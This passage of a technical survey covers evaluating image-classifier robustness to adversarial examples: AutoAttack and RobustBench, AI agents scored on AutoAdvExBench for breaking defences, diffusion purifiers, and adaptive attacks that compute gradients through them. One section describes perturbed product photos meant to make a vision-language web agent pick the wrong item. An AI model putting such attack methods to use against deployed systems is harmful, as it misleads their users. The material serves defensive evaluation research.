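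Square Attack also helps reveal unreliable results. An attacker who can use gradients should do at least as well as one who can't, so if Square Attack succeeds where the gradient attacks failed, the gradients are probably misleading. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than a further 0.2 points, and the leaderboard flags the entry. Croce and colleagues added this after testing a defence with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and a simple adaptive attack to 7.4%.

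### The top entries

The newest entries on these leaderboards are from 2024, so they don't show what the best models of 2026 can do.

| Leaderboard | Top model | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
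| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L | 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Bartoldson and colleagues used the first model in their check of invalid images. Its training data included 300 million synthetic pictures. For comparison, the best CIFAR-10 entry in 2021 scored 66.56%, and the network by Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%.

RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any accepted attack has produced, so an outsider with a better attack can change the ranking. On its main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 16 of the 99 entries have lower accuracy under another attack than under AutoAttack. The difference is at most 0.13 percentage points for 11 of them and more than two points for four.

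| Model | AutoAttack alone | Lowest known accuracy | Flagged as unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 75.28% (1st) | 73.10% (2nd) | no |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 72.08% (3rd) | 68.94% (7th) | no |
| Network with a neural ODE block | 71.28% (5th) | 64.20% (16th) | yes |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% (94th) | 7.40% (94th) | yes |

The other 83 entries have the same figure in both columns. For some of them, outsiders may have tried stronger attacks and failed, but for others perhaps nobody has tried.

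All of these figures are for a single budget, and the ranking can change at other budgets.

### Overfitting to a standard attack

MeanSparse is an addition to a trained network that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. Bunzel's comparison lists the first MeanSparse model in the table as the most robust. Several of the networks that use MeanSparse also appear on the leaderboards without it. The next table compares three of these networks with and without MeanSparse, including one on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

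| Base network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appeared to add between 1.0 and 2.1 points to the score of each of the three networks. Under an attack adapted to MeanSparse, all three did slightly worse than they had without it. AutoAttack's warning flag was not triggered in any of the three cases, probably because it is triggered only when Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks. A defence that hinders both kinds of attack does not trigger it.

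AutoAttack is a fixed attack, so it can reward this kind of change even if nobody designed MeanSparse to beat it. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a defence, all with a true robust accuracy of 60%, and AutoAttack overestimates their accuracy by zero to three points. The developer keeps the version that scores 63% and reports an improvement. A larger set of photographs reduces the similar error from tuning on test images, described in the previous section, but it would not reduce this one, because AutoAttack would miss the same kinds of adversarial example on the new photographs.

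Attacks can overfit too. Croce and colleagues note that researchers often tried new attacks on the same two defended networks. On one of these, the best attack led the second-best by only 0.03 points, which is little evidence of how either would do on other models.

Croce and colleagues said they would replace AutoAttack if another standard attack did consistently better with similar computation. For now, the attack that developers must defend against is fixed. The public code repository, *auto-attack* (fra31, 2020), had no updates between May 2024 and September 2025.

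### Admission rules

Croce and colleagues accept a model only if

- its gradients are not zero in general
- it always gives the same output for the same picture
- it does not run an optimisation loop while classifying

Most of the attacks in AutoAttack follow gradients, so they have no direction to follow when a defence's gradients are zero. A tester can substitute an approximate gradient (BPDA), but has to choose a suitable one for each defence, which is hard to standardise. If a defence runs an optimisation loop, its gradients are very difficult to compute or take a lot of computation.

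Randomness in a defence makes gradients noisy, and averaging them (expectation over transformation, or EOT) is not always enough to overcome the noise. It also makes robust accuracy harder to define. If a system classifies an adversarial image correctly on 90% of runs, an attacker who can submit the image ten times has about a 65% chance of causing at least one error. A leaderboard would need a rule for how many tries to allow.

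These rules exclude most purifiers. For example, each of the four cleaning steps that Chen and colleagues tried on DAmageNet breaks at least one rule. JPEG compression rounds numbers, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Pixel deflection and randomisation use random choices. Total variance minimisation solves an optimisation problem for each picture. Purifiers based on diffusion models usually add random noise before removing it, and AutoAttack has given inflated scores for some of them. A network that removes noise in one fixed pass could qualify if its gradients are usable.

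In 2021 Croce and colleagues said they would relax the three rules once a reliable standard test existed for the excluded defences, but their project documentation still lists all three. MultiRobustBench has similar limits.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that RobustBench's entry conditions could discourage some kinds of research, but they consider a reliable ranking more important than an inclusive one. That seems right for the ranking itself, since a purifier with an inflated score could easily take first place. But we can't judge a purifier by its absence from the leaderboard. And comparing a purifier's AutoAttack score from a paper with RobustBench's figures is unfair to the models on the leaderboard, which had to meet conditions that make the attack more reliable.

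### Are AutoAttack's images too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues object that AutoAttack's images at 8/255 are too easy to detect. Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a mixture of wave patterns. AutoAttack's changes look irregular in the picture but leave a clear trace in the strengths of these patterns, which an ordinary classifier can learn to recognise. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) tested the method at several budgets.

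The table gives results for the version that takes only the picture as input. The last column is calculated from the published scores, assuming the tests used equal numbers of attacked and clean pictures.

| Pictures and budget | Attack success without the detector | Attacked pictures missed | Clean pictures wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 100% | 0.0% | about 4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 93.1% | 5.3% | about 28% |
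| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 49.6% | 22.7% | about 41% |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 100% | 0.7% | about 29% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 100% | 8.7% | about 45% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 99.9% | 43.7% | about 55% |

The detector works very well on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but its ImageNet results are much weaker than the paper's headline detection rate of 99.3% suggests. Lorenz and colleagues' main measure multiplies the attack's success rate by the share of attacked pictures that the detector misses. It doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that rejected every picture would get a perfect score. A second version, which also uses the classifier's internal signals, did better on ImageNet. At 4/255 it missed 2.7% of attacked pictures and, by calculation, rejected about 10% of clean ones.

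The trace also comes mainly from Auto-PGD. When Lorenz and colleagues ran AutoAttack's parts separately on CIFAR-10, the picture-only detector scored 94 and 91 out of 100 on the two Auto-PGD attacks, but only 60 on FAB and 64 on Square Attack. With equal numbers of attacked and clean pictures, a detector that rejected every picture would score 67. The classifier they attacked had no defence, so in the full AutoAttack, Auto-PGD probably fooled it on nearly every picture and left almost none for FAB and Square Attack.

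Lorenz and colleagues also concluded that results on CIFAR-10's tiny pictures may not carry over to larger ones. They found that AutoAttack's images became easier to detect as resolution increased, while images from DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks stayed hard to detect. The picture-only detector missed 11.0% of AutoAttack images made from ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, but only 4.3% at 64 × 64. Its overall score, which also counts false alarms, rose only from 79.8 to 81.4.

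The main reply is that a detector is a separate defence, which an attacker can also target. AutoAttack tries only to make the classifier wrong, so it has no reason to hide its traces. An attacker who knew about the detector could instead maximise

L(z, y) − λ · D(z)

where D(z) is the detector's estimate that picture z is adversarial and λ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. Neither paper by Lorenz and colleagues tests such an attack. Earlier detectors have a poor record against attackers who know about them, and Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017.

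So the criticism does little to undermine AutoAttack as a test of classifiers. It does point to a gap in the RobustBench leaderboard, where every model must give a label and so can't refuse a suspicious image. A leaderboard for systems that can refuse would need to count false alarms as well as missed attacks, and to test attacks on the detector and classifier together.

### AutoAdvExBench

RobustBench excludes defences that need adaptive attacks, largely because these attacks take experts a long time. AutoAdvExBench, released in March 2025, tests whether AI agents can do this work. Each agent gets a defence's code, a working version that classifies images, 1,000 images and a limit on how much each image may be changed. It then has to alter the images within that limit. The agent may also get the paper describing the defence, though this did not help in early trials.

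Carlini and colleagues looked for defences in 612,495 papers and narrowed these to 211 clearly relevant and varied papers with public code. Most of that code still would not run after a few hours' work. They ended up with 51 implementations from 46 papers, including purifiers, detectors and adversarially trained models. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which are simplified versions of published ones with readable code.

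The preferred result is a graph of every defence's robust accuracy, in order. For a single number, Carlini and colleagues suggest counting an attack as successful if it cuts robust accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy. A defence with 90% clean accuracy therefore counts as broken at 44% robust accuracy but not at 46%.

| Agent | Date | Course defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
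| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

The July figures, which Carlini and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, are the newest published scores that are easy to find. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

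Messy research code caused much of the difficulty in March. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 and a full PGD attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. These tasks partly test programming skill, so an agent could get much better results without knowing any more about adversarial examples.

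Even a perfect agent might not reach 100%. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench would count as broken only if its accuracy fell below 46.8%, and no known attack has pushed it below 73.71%. A few of the 51 defences use adversarial training, and some of those may also be too robust to count as broken. Published attacks on some of the defences could have helped the agents, since the agents' models may have seen those attacks in training. But giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not improve its results much.

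### Leaderboards with automated attackers

If agents become reliable, a leaderboard could use the same agent to attack every defence, with the same tools and the same limits on time and money. The agent would write a different attack for each defence. The leaderboard could then include purifiers, because the organisers would no longer need one attack that works on everything. They would still have to decide how to score randomised defences.

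In March 2025 the agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, not counting the computer that ran the attacks. At the higher price, testing all 99 entries on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard would have cost about $370. The tests could settle whether the 83 entries with no lower figure are as robust as they look.

A program can check a successful attack by confirming that each picture is within the budget and that the system gets it wrong, whether or not the agent understood the defence. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the agent may have been unable to run the code. The leaderboard should record how far the agent got, and list a defence as untested if the agent could not run its code.

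Each score would also need a date and the name of the agent used. The share of research defences broken rose from 21% to 37% between March and July 2025, although the defences had not changed, so a purifier that survived in March might not have survived in July. The organisers would have to rerun old entries whenever they adopted a better agent. Developers could still overfit by testing their defences against the same agent before submitting them, though this is harder when each run can produce a different attack.

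Each run would also produce 1,000 altered images made against that defence. A dataset maker could add the successful ones to the dataset, which would then include images computed against purifiers as well as ordinary classifiers.

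## Comparing purification methods on the same images

RobustBench's rules exclude most purifiers, so published comparisons of them usually come from papers that use different images, classifiers and attacks. Testing purifiers on the same stored images removes most of these differences, but it only shows how well they work against attacks that don't take the purifier into account.

### How purifiers change an image

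The simplest purifiers are fixed filters. An averaging filter replaces each pixel with the mean of its neighbourhood, which cancels opposite changes to neighbouring pixels. But if an attack brightens a whole area by eight levels, the filter does not remove the change. Averaging also blurs fine detail that the classifier may need.

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. Three bits give eight levels about 36 apart, so if an attack changes a value from 100 to 108, both round to 109 and the change disappears. But if it changes 89 to 93, the first rounds to 73 and the second to 109, so a change of 4 grows to 36. JPEG compression rounds the strengths of wave patterns instead of colour values.

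Generative purifiers redraw the picture with a network that has learned what ordinary pictures look like. An early example is Defense-GAN (described in Amerehi and Healy, 2025, *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*). Its generator turns a list of numbers into a picture. The purifier searches for the list whose picture is closest to the input, then gives that picture to the classifier. Ideally the generator can't reproduce the adversarial pattern, but it may also fail to reproduce the object. In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) tried two purifiers that rebuild ImageNet pictures with part of the image generator DALL·E 2. Clean accuracy was 31.2% and 36.9%, compared with 74.9% for the classifier CLIP without a purifier.

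*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that fills in hidden patches of a picture from the visible ones. On a clean picture, the network relies mostly on visible patches that resemble the missing one. Adversarial noise makes it rely on distant, dissimilar patches, and the purifier adjusts the picture to reduce this effect. Dou and colleagues also fine-tuned some versions with a classification loss. Those versions may work better with one classifier than with others, so a tester should try them with several.

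### DiffPure and the noise level

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from pictures a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to build DiffPure, which works as follows:

1. Choose a noise level t\* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost pure noise).
2. Add random noise to the picture, up to that level.
3. Run the diffusion model from t\* back to 0, removing some of the noise at each step.
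4. Give the result to the classifier.

The second step computes

noisy picture = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

where x is the input picture, n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t\* rises. With the noise schedule normally used for these models, t\* = 0.1 gives an α of about 0.90. The added noise then has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, five times the usual perturbation budget of eight. Nie and colleagues remove it in steps of 0.001, so this setting takes 100 steps.

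The noise masks the perturbation, and the diffusion model then reconstructs the picture from what remains. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and adversarial pictures more alike. But the noise also hides the object, starting with its fine details, and if t\* is too high, the diffusion model may fill in details of something else. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes the same trade-off, in which too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much removes the picture's meaning.

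Nie and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The limit is the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t\*. A user can't find the best t\* by minimising this limit, because it is lowest at t\* = 0, where the purifier does nothing.

The best level therefore has to be found by experiment. On CIFAR-10, raising t\* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%. Under live attacks, the best levels were 0.075 for l-infinity noise, 0.1 for l2 noise and 0.15 for pixel shifts. The type of attack is unknown in deployment, so a fair test should use one level for all of them.

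### Purifying the embedding

CLIPure purifies the embedding that CLIP computes from a picture, rather than the picture itself. CLIP normally chooses the class whose caption, such as "a photo of a dog", has the embedding most similar to the picture's. In the faster version, CLIPure-Cos, Zhang and colleagues turn the picture's embedding in small steps towards that of a caption that names no object, "a photo of a.", before CLIP chooses a class. The idea is that attacked pictures have embeddings unlike those of ordinary photographs, and that moving them towards this caption makes them more alike. The method changes only the embedding's direction, because length doesn't affect how CLIP compares embeddings.

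CLIPure-Cos needs no generative model. On CIFAR-10 it took 0.41 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.36 for CLIP alone. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 76.3% with it and 74.9% without. But it works only with models like CLIP, so a tester can't put it in front of a ResNet-50. A fair comparison with DiffPure would use the same CLIP model as the classifier for both.

### A fair protocol

A fair comparison changes only the purifier and keeps the classifier's weights, the image files and the input size fixed. It also tests the classifier without a purifier. The tester chooses each purifier's settings on development images, then reports four things.

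| Measurement | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Purified clean accuracy | how much the purifier harms ordinary images |
| Purified adversarial accuracy | how well the whole system does on the stored attacks |
| Run time per image, on the same hardware | whether the purifier is practical |
| Results of repeated runs | how much the score depends on the purifier's random choices |

Purified clean accuracy matters because, as Amerehi and Healy point out, a real system can't identify adversarial images in advance, so it has to purify every image.

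The comparison should also include simple purifiers, such as JPEG compression, at settings that do similar harm to clean images. Otherwise a purifier could look better just because its developer accepted more damage to those images. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, match purifiers by how much they reduce accuracy on unattacked images. If a diffusion purifier lowers this accuracy by 3 points, they use the JPEG setting that lowers it the most without exceeding 3 points.

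Run time often determines how many images a tester can use. On an older V100 GPU, Nie and colleagues measured 17.1 seconds per ImageNet image at t\* = 0.15, compared with 0.06 seconds for the classifier alone. At that speed, one pass through the hypothetical 90,000-image dataset from an earlier section would take almost 18 days. Many purification papers therefore use 512 images.

### A paired comparison

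Suppose a tester runs two purifiers on the same 512 adversarial images, with the same classifier. The classifier labels 320 images correctly (62.5%) after purifier A and 300 (58.6%) after purifier B.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 285 | 35 |
| A wrong | 15 | 177 |

The gap is 20 images, or 3.9 percentage points. If the two scores came from separate samples of 512 images, the standard error of the gap would be

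√(0.625 × 0.375/512 + 0.586 × 0.414/512) = 3.1 points

The 95% range would then run from about −2 to 10 points, so B might actually be better. But both purifiers had the same images, and 462 of the 512 gave the same result for both. Only the 50 disagreements say anything about which purifier is better. With b images right only for A, c right only for B, and n images in total, the paired standard error is

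√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(50 − 400/512)/512 = 1.4 points

The range is now about 1.2 to 6.6 points, which favours A. If the purifiers were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would happen less than 1% of the time. The calculation requires each purifier's result on every image, but most papers publish only the totals.

A purifier that uses randomness can give different results on the same image. If the tester runs A twice and the answers for 20 images change between right and wrong, some of the 50 disagreements between A and B may also be due to chance. The tester can get a better comparison by running each purifier several times, recording its share of correct answers for each image, and calculating the average and standard error of the 512 differences between A's and B's shares.

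The tester also has to say how the runs combine into one score. If a single run has a 60% chance of classifying an image correctly, a majority vote over five independent runs has about a 68% chance. If a single run has only a 40% chance, voting lowers it to about 32% when the wrong runs all agree on one label. Voting also takes five times as long as a single run, so the reported run time should cover all five.

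### Results on images made without the purifier

In April 2025, Amerehi and Healy tested DiffPure at t\* = 0.15 on ImageNet. Their attack changes the strengths (magnitudes) or positions (phases) of a picture's wave patterns, the pixels directly, or a combination of these. It has no fixed budget, but the search penalises the l2 size of the change. They computed the adversarial images against the classifier alone and used three sets of 512 images. These are the average accuracies for ResNet-50.

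| Attack | Without purifier | With DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.69% | 70.08% |
| Pixels | 1.17% | 64.29% |
| Magnitude | 12.96% | 67.06% |
| Phase | 12.73% | 67.02% |
| Magnitude and phase | 9.70% | 65.27% |
| All three | 1.04% | 64.26% |

DiffPure recovered most of the lost accuracy on all five attacks. After purification, accuracy on the pixel attack was still 12.4 points below the original 76.69%. The purifier lowered accuracy on clean images by 6.6 points, and the attack accounted for the other 5.8. For the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, the attack accounted for only about 1.5 points after purification, while the purifier lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.5 and 5.7 points.

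Nie and colleagues found even less remaining damage when they computed AutoAttack images against the classifier alone. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure scored 89.6% on l-infinity images that had reduced the undefended classifier to zero, and 89.0% on clean images. On ImageNet, it scored 67.0% on attacked images and 67.8% on clean ones. A purifier can hardly do better on attacked images than on clean ones, so these tests can barely distinguish purifiers by how well they remove attacks. They can still show which purifier does less harm to clean images. They are also a poor guide to performance against a stronger attacker, since AutoAttack run against the purifier and classifier together lowered the CIFAR-10 score to 70.6%.

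Amerehi and Healy also tried lower noise levels, using one set of 512 images.

| Classifier | t\* | Purified clean accuracy | Average purified adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 73.05% | 63.44% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.125 | 72.66% | 65.39% |
| Swin-B | 0.1 | 80.27% | 79.41% |
| Swin-B | 0.125 | 78.32% | 78.71% |

With more noise, ResNet-50 scored higher on attacked images and slightly lower on clean ones, as expected from the trade-off. Swin-B scored higher on both at the lower noise level. These differences are small for 512 images, and paired results would show whether they are real. The scores at 0.15 don't belong in this table because they are averages over three sets of images. ResNet-50 without a purifier scored 76.7% on those sets and 78.1% on the single set.

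### Blur and patches

The frequency attacks make small changes across the whole picture, which suits a purifier that adds noise everywhere. Blur and patches are different. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, built a purifier that tries to work out how the attacker altered the picture. For a blurred input, it looks for a sharp picture and a blur that together reproduce what it received. It minimises

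U(x) + λ₁ · S(e) + λ₂ · ‖z − f(x, e)‖²

Here z is the received picture, x is the purifier's estimate of the clean picture, and e describes the alteration, such as the weights of the blur. U uses a diffusion model to measure how unnatural x looks, and S measures the size of the alteration. f applies the alteration to x, and the last term is small when the result is close to z. The purifier improves x and e in turn, for up to 500 steps.

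The standard version requires the type of alteration to be specified in advance. A second version, NAPPure-joint, allows for blur, patches, pixel shifts and ordinary noise at once. Nan and colleagues tested both on 512 images of traffic signs and 512 from CIFAR-10.

| Test | No purifier | DiffPure | NAPPure | NAPPure-joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, blur | 57.4% | 61.5% | 86.9% | 76.2% |
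| Traffic signs, patch | 13.7% | 46.3% | 74.2% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 9.6% | 59.4% | 66.4% | 60.5% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 10.7% | 69.7% | 76.8% | 76.4% |

Nan and colleagues computed the attacks separately against each defence, so the defences were not tested on a shared, stored set of images. They don't explain in the main paper how the attack followed gradients through NAPPure's long search. If gradients were harder to follow through NAPPure than through DiffPure, part of NAPPure's lead could come from a weaker attack.

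Much of the benefit depends on knowing the attack type. Averaged over all four types on CIFAR-10, NAPPure beat DiffPure by 10.7 points, but NAPPure-joint, which isn't told the type, beat it by only 1.9. The blur test also needs a control. The attack starts from an even 5 × 5 blur and only adjusts the blur's weights, so the pictures are blurry whatever the attacker does. Running the same purifiers on evenly blurred pictures would show how much of the gain comes from ordinary sharpening.

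### Screenshots at native resolution

Most of these tests use small pictures with one main object. In November 2026, Lin and colleagues tested purifiers on the inputs of a web agent, a program that reads web pages and chooses actions. Their agent uses the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. In one task, it is given a 960 × 540 pixel shop page with five products and must choose the one a customer asked for. In another, TextVQA, it answers questions about photographs that contain text.

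Diffusion purifiers usually shrink their input to the size the diffusion model was trained on, here 256 × 256 pixels, which can make small text unreadable. Lin and colleagues instead divided the full-size input into overlapping tiles, purified each tile with Divide-and-Conquer and blended the results. Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise where the model's attention is highest. The table shows how much clean accuracy it lost.

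| Task | Input shrunk to 256 × 256 | Tiles at full size |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about text | 35.7 points | 4.0 points |
| Shop pages | 16.5 points | 3.0 points |

The purifier lost 4.0 points on text with a vote over 20 runs and 10.8 points with the average score of four runs, so most of the larger apparent loss came from how the runs were combined.

For the shop pages, Lin and colleagues prepared eight perturbations per page against the agent's model without a purifier. They call this a grey-box attack because the attacker knows the model and the task but not the defence. Each perturbation changes the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 to make the agent choose that product. The changes are visible, but two annotators could still recognise the products. Lin and colleagues designed three of the eight to survive JPEG compression, resizing, noise and blur. They scored each defence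 on the perturbation that harmed it most on each page.

| Defence | Clean points lost | Accuracy on 60 attacked pages | Accuracy on 273 new attacked pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| Three-bit colour | 3.0 | 36.7% | 39.2% |
| Random noise, 8 levels | 2.5 | 30.0% | 42.7% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 200 steps | 3.0 | 88.3% | 85.0% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 83.2% |
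| One noise level everywhere, t\* = 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 79.5% |

The diffusion purifiers did roughly twice as well as the simple ones, while losing about the same amount of accuracy on clean images. The four-step diffusion purifier nearly matched the 200-step version and took 1.05 seconds per run instead of 45.57.

SSNI, a purifier that estimates a noise level for each input, scored 56.7% on the 60 attacked pages. A fixed noise level of 0.175 scored 75.0% with the same clean accuracy. SSNI added too little noise because its estimator did not distinguish smooth perturbations from ordinary content.

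In the text task, the result of a stored test depends on how its images were prepared. At a budget of 8/255, JPEG at quality 20 kept accuracy at 66.9% on a set whose hardened images were made to survive qualities from 60 to 95. Adding one version made to survive qualities down to 10 lowered accuracy to 57.1%, although the attacker still didn't know which defence was in use. A dataset should therefore record any compression or resizing that its images were designed to survive.

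### Which published numbers are comparable

Four recent papers show how much the test settings vary.

| Paper | Test images | Model that reads the purified input | Attack computed against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amerehi and Healy | three sets of 512 from ImageNet | ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-B | the classifier alone |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 per dataset | CLIP | purifier and classifier together |
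| Nan and colleagues | 512 traffic signs, 512 from CIFAR-10 | one small network for each dataset | each defence separately |
| Lin and colleagues, main test | 60 shop pages, then 273 new ones | Qwen3-VL-8B | the agent's model alone |

The scores in the first, third and fourth papers do not show which purifier is best, because each comes from a different test. The first paper's 64.29% is for small changes to ImageNet photographs, the third's 74.2% is for patches on traffic signs, and the fourth's 87.5% is for a choice between five products.

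Even figures for one purifier can be hard to compare. DiffPure's accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures is 67.0% in Nie and colleagues' AutoAttack test, 64.3% in Amerehi and Healy's pixel test, and 44.4% in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The first two tests used images computed against ResNet-50 alone, but with different attacks and photographs. The third figure is for an attack that also targeted the purifier. Zhang and colleagues probably took it from Nie and colleagues, who published the same result for DiffPure with a WideResNet-50-2 on 512 images. Zhang and colleagues' table compares it with CLIPure's score on CLIP with 1,000 images, so the gap between the two scores reflects the classifier and the photographs as well as the purifier.

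The name "DiffPure" can also refer to different software, since Nan and colleagues replaced its diffusion model with a newer one. Reported run times also vary with the setup. Nie and colleagues report 10.56 seconds per CIFAR-10 image at t\* = 0.1 on a V100 GPU, and Zhang and colleagues report 2.22 seconds on a newer 4090.

Rerunning an older purifier solves many of these problems, if the tester first checks that the new copy works as well as the original. Lin and colleagues checked their copy of Divide-and-Conquer on ImageNet and got 69.5% clean accuracy, compared with a published 74.5%. They used only 256 images, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 63.6% to 74.9%. That includes the published figure, but their copy could still be several points worse than the original.

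Authors could release their purified images with the classifier's prediction for each one. Other researchers could then compare a new purifier with an old one image by image, without spending days rerunning the old one.

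## Testing purifiers with attacks that know the defence

Images made against a classifier alone are an easy test for a purifier, because the attacker never had to find a change that survives purification. For example, a purifier might replace two neighbouring pixels with their average and pass the result to a classifier whose loss rises by 1 for each level added to the first pixel and falls by 0.4 for each level added to the second. If each pixel can change by at most eight levels, an attacker who considers only the classifier raises the first pixel and lowers the second by eight levels each. The average stays the same, so the purifier removes the attack completely.

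An attacker who computes the gradient through the purifier finds that adding one level to either pixel raises the loss by 0.3. The attacker therefore adds eight levels to both, which raises their average by eight levels and the loss by 4.8. The first attack would have raised the loss by 11.2 without a purifier, but only the second attack raises it when the purifier is used.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect with the diffusion purifier DiffPure. They placed it in front of a ResNet-50 and tested the combined system on photographs that the ResNet-50 alone classified correctly. The system mislabelled 4.8% of the unaltered photographs and 6.0% of those attacked with PGD at 4/255 against the ResNet-50 alone. When they computed the attack through a different purifier, the error rate rose to 63.6%.

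### Depth, memory and randomness

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure runs a denoising network 100 times before the classifier receives the picture. To attack the whole system, PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original picture, which means multiplying together the derivatives of all 100 steps. The gradient would shrink to about 0.003% of its size if each step reduced it by a tenth, or grow almost 14,000-fold if each step enlarged it by a tenth. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, point out that each step passes through tens of network layers, so the full calculation involves thousands of layers.

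Memory is a more immediate obstacle, because ordinary backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, keeps the network's internal signals from every step until the calculation is finished. Kang and colleagues compared its memory use with that of a method that recomputes the signals one step at a time, using a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 pictures on a GPU with about 49 GB of memory.

| Denoising steps | Ordinary backpropagation | Recomputing each step |
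|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.5 GB | 2.8 GB |
| 10 | 23.7 GB | 2.7 GB |
| 20 | 38.8 GB | 2.8 GB |
| 30 | did not fit | 2.9 GB |
| 1,000 | did not fit | 3.9 GB |

DiffPure also draws new random noise on every run, so the gradient from a single run may point the wrong way. Averaging gradients over several runs helps but multiplies the computation. An attack with 100 PGD steps, 20 runs per step and 100 denoising steps per run needs 200,000 passes through the denoising network for one picture, not counting the gradient calculations.

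### Approximate and exact gradients

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradients from several runs. Suppose five runs give gradients of 0.3, −0.1, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1 for one pixel. The average is 0.1, so the attacker raises the pixel's value, although an attacker using only the second or fourth run would have lowered it. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so averaging 20 runs reduces it by a factor of about 4.5 compared with a single run.

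Attackers use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) when a purifier's derivative is unusable or takes too much computation. The attacker runs the real purifier forwards but substitutes an approximate derivative when working backwards. In the simplest version, the attacker calculates this derivative as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. For example, reducing an image to three-bit colour changes a brightness of 100 to 109, and the true derivative of this step is zero almost everywhere. A BPDA attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 109 and uses it to adjust the original 100.

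This works well if the purifier's output closely resembles its input. Diffusion purifiers change the image too much, as Lee and Kim showed in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. Lee and Kim retested several CIFAR-10 purifiers at 8/255, using gradients computed through the purifier or a shortened version of it.

| Purifier | Robust accuracy under BPDA | With gradients through the purifier |
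|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| ADP, a related method | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| GDMP, a diffusion purifier with guidance | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO, which predicts each pixel's clean colour | 47.2% | 0.0% |

Testing with a weak attack can also make the wrong design look better. GDMP's guidance steers the purified picture back towards the input to preserve the object. Lee and Kim compared no guidance with two kinds of guidance that use different measures of similarity.

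| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, gradients through a shortened purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Under BPDA the three versions look equally robust, so a developer would choose the last one for its clean accuracy. The stronger attack reverses the order, probably because guidance that preserves more of the object also preserves more of the perturbation.

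In their own tests of DiffPure, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method instead of BPDA. This method treats denoising as a continuous process described by a differential equation, and gets the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction, so the attacker doesn't have to store the internal signals. The gradient is exact in theory, but a computer solves both equations in small steps, and the resulting errors can make the gradient misleading.

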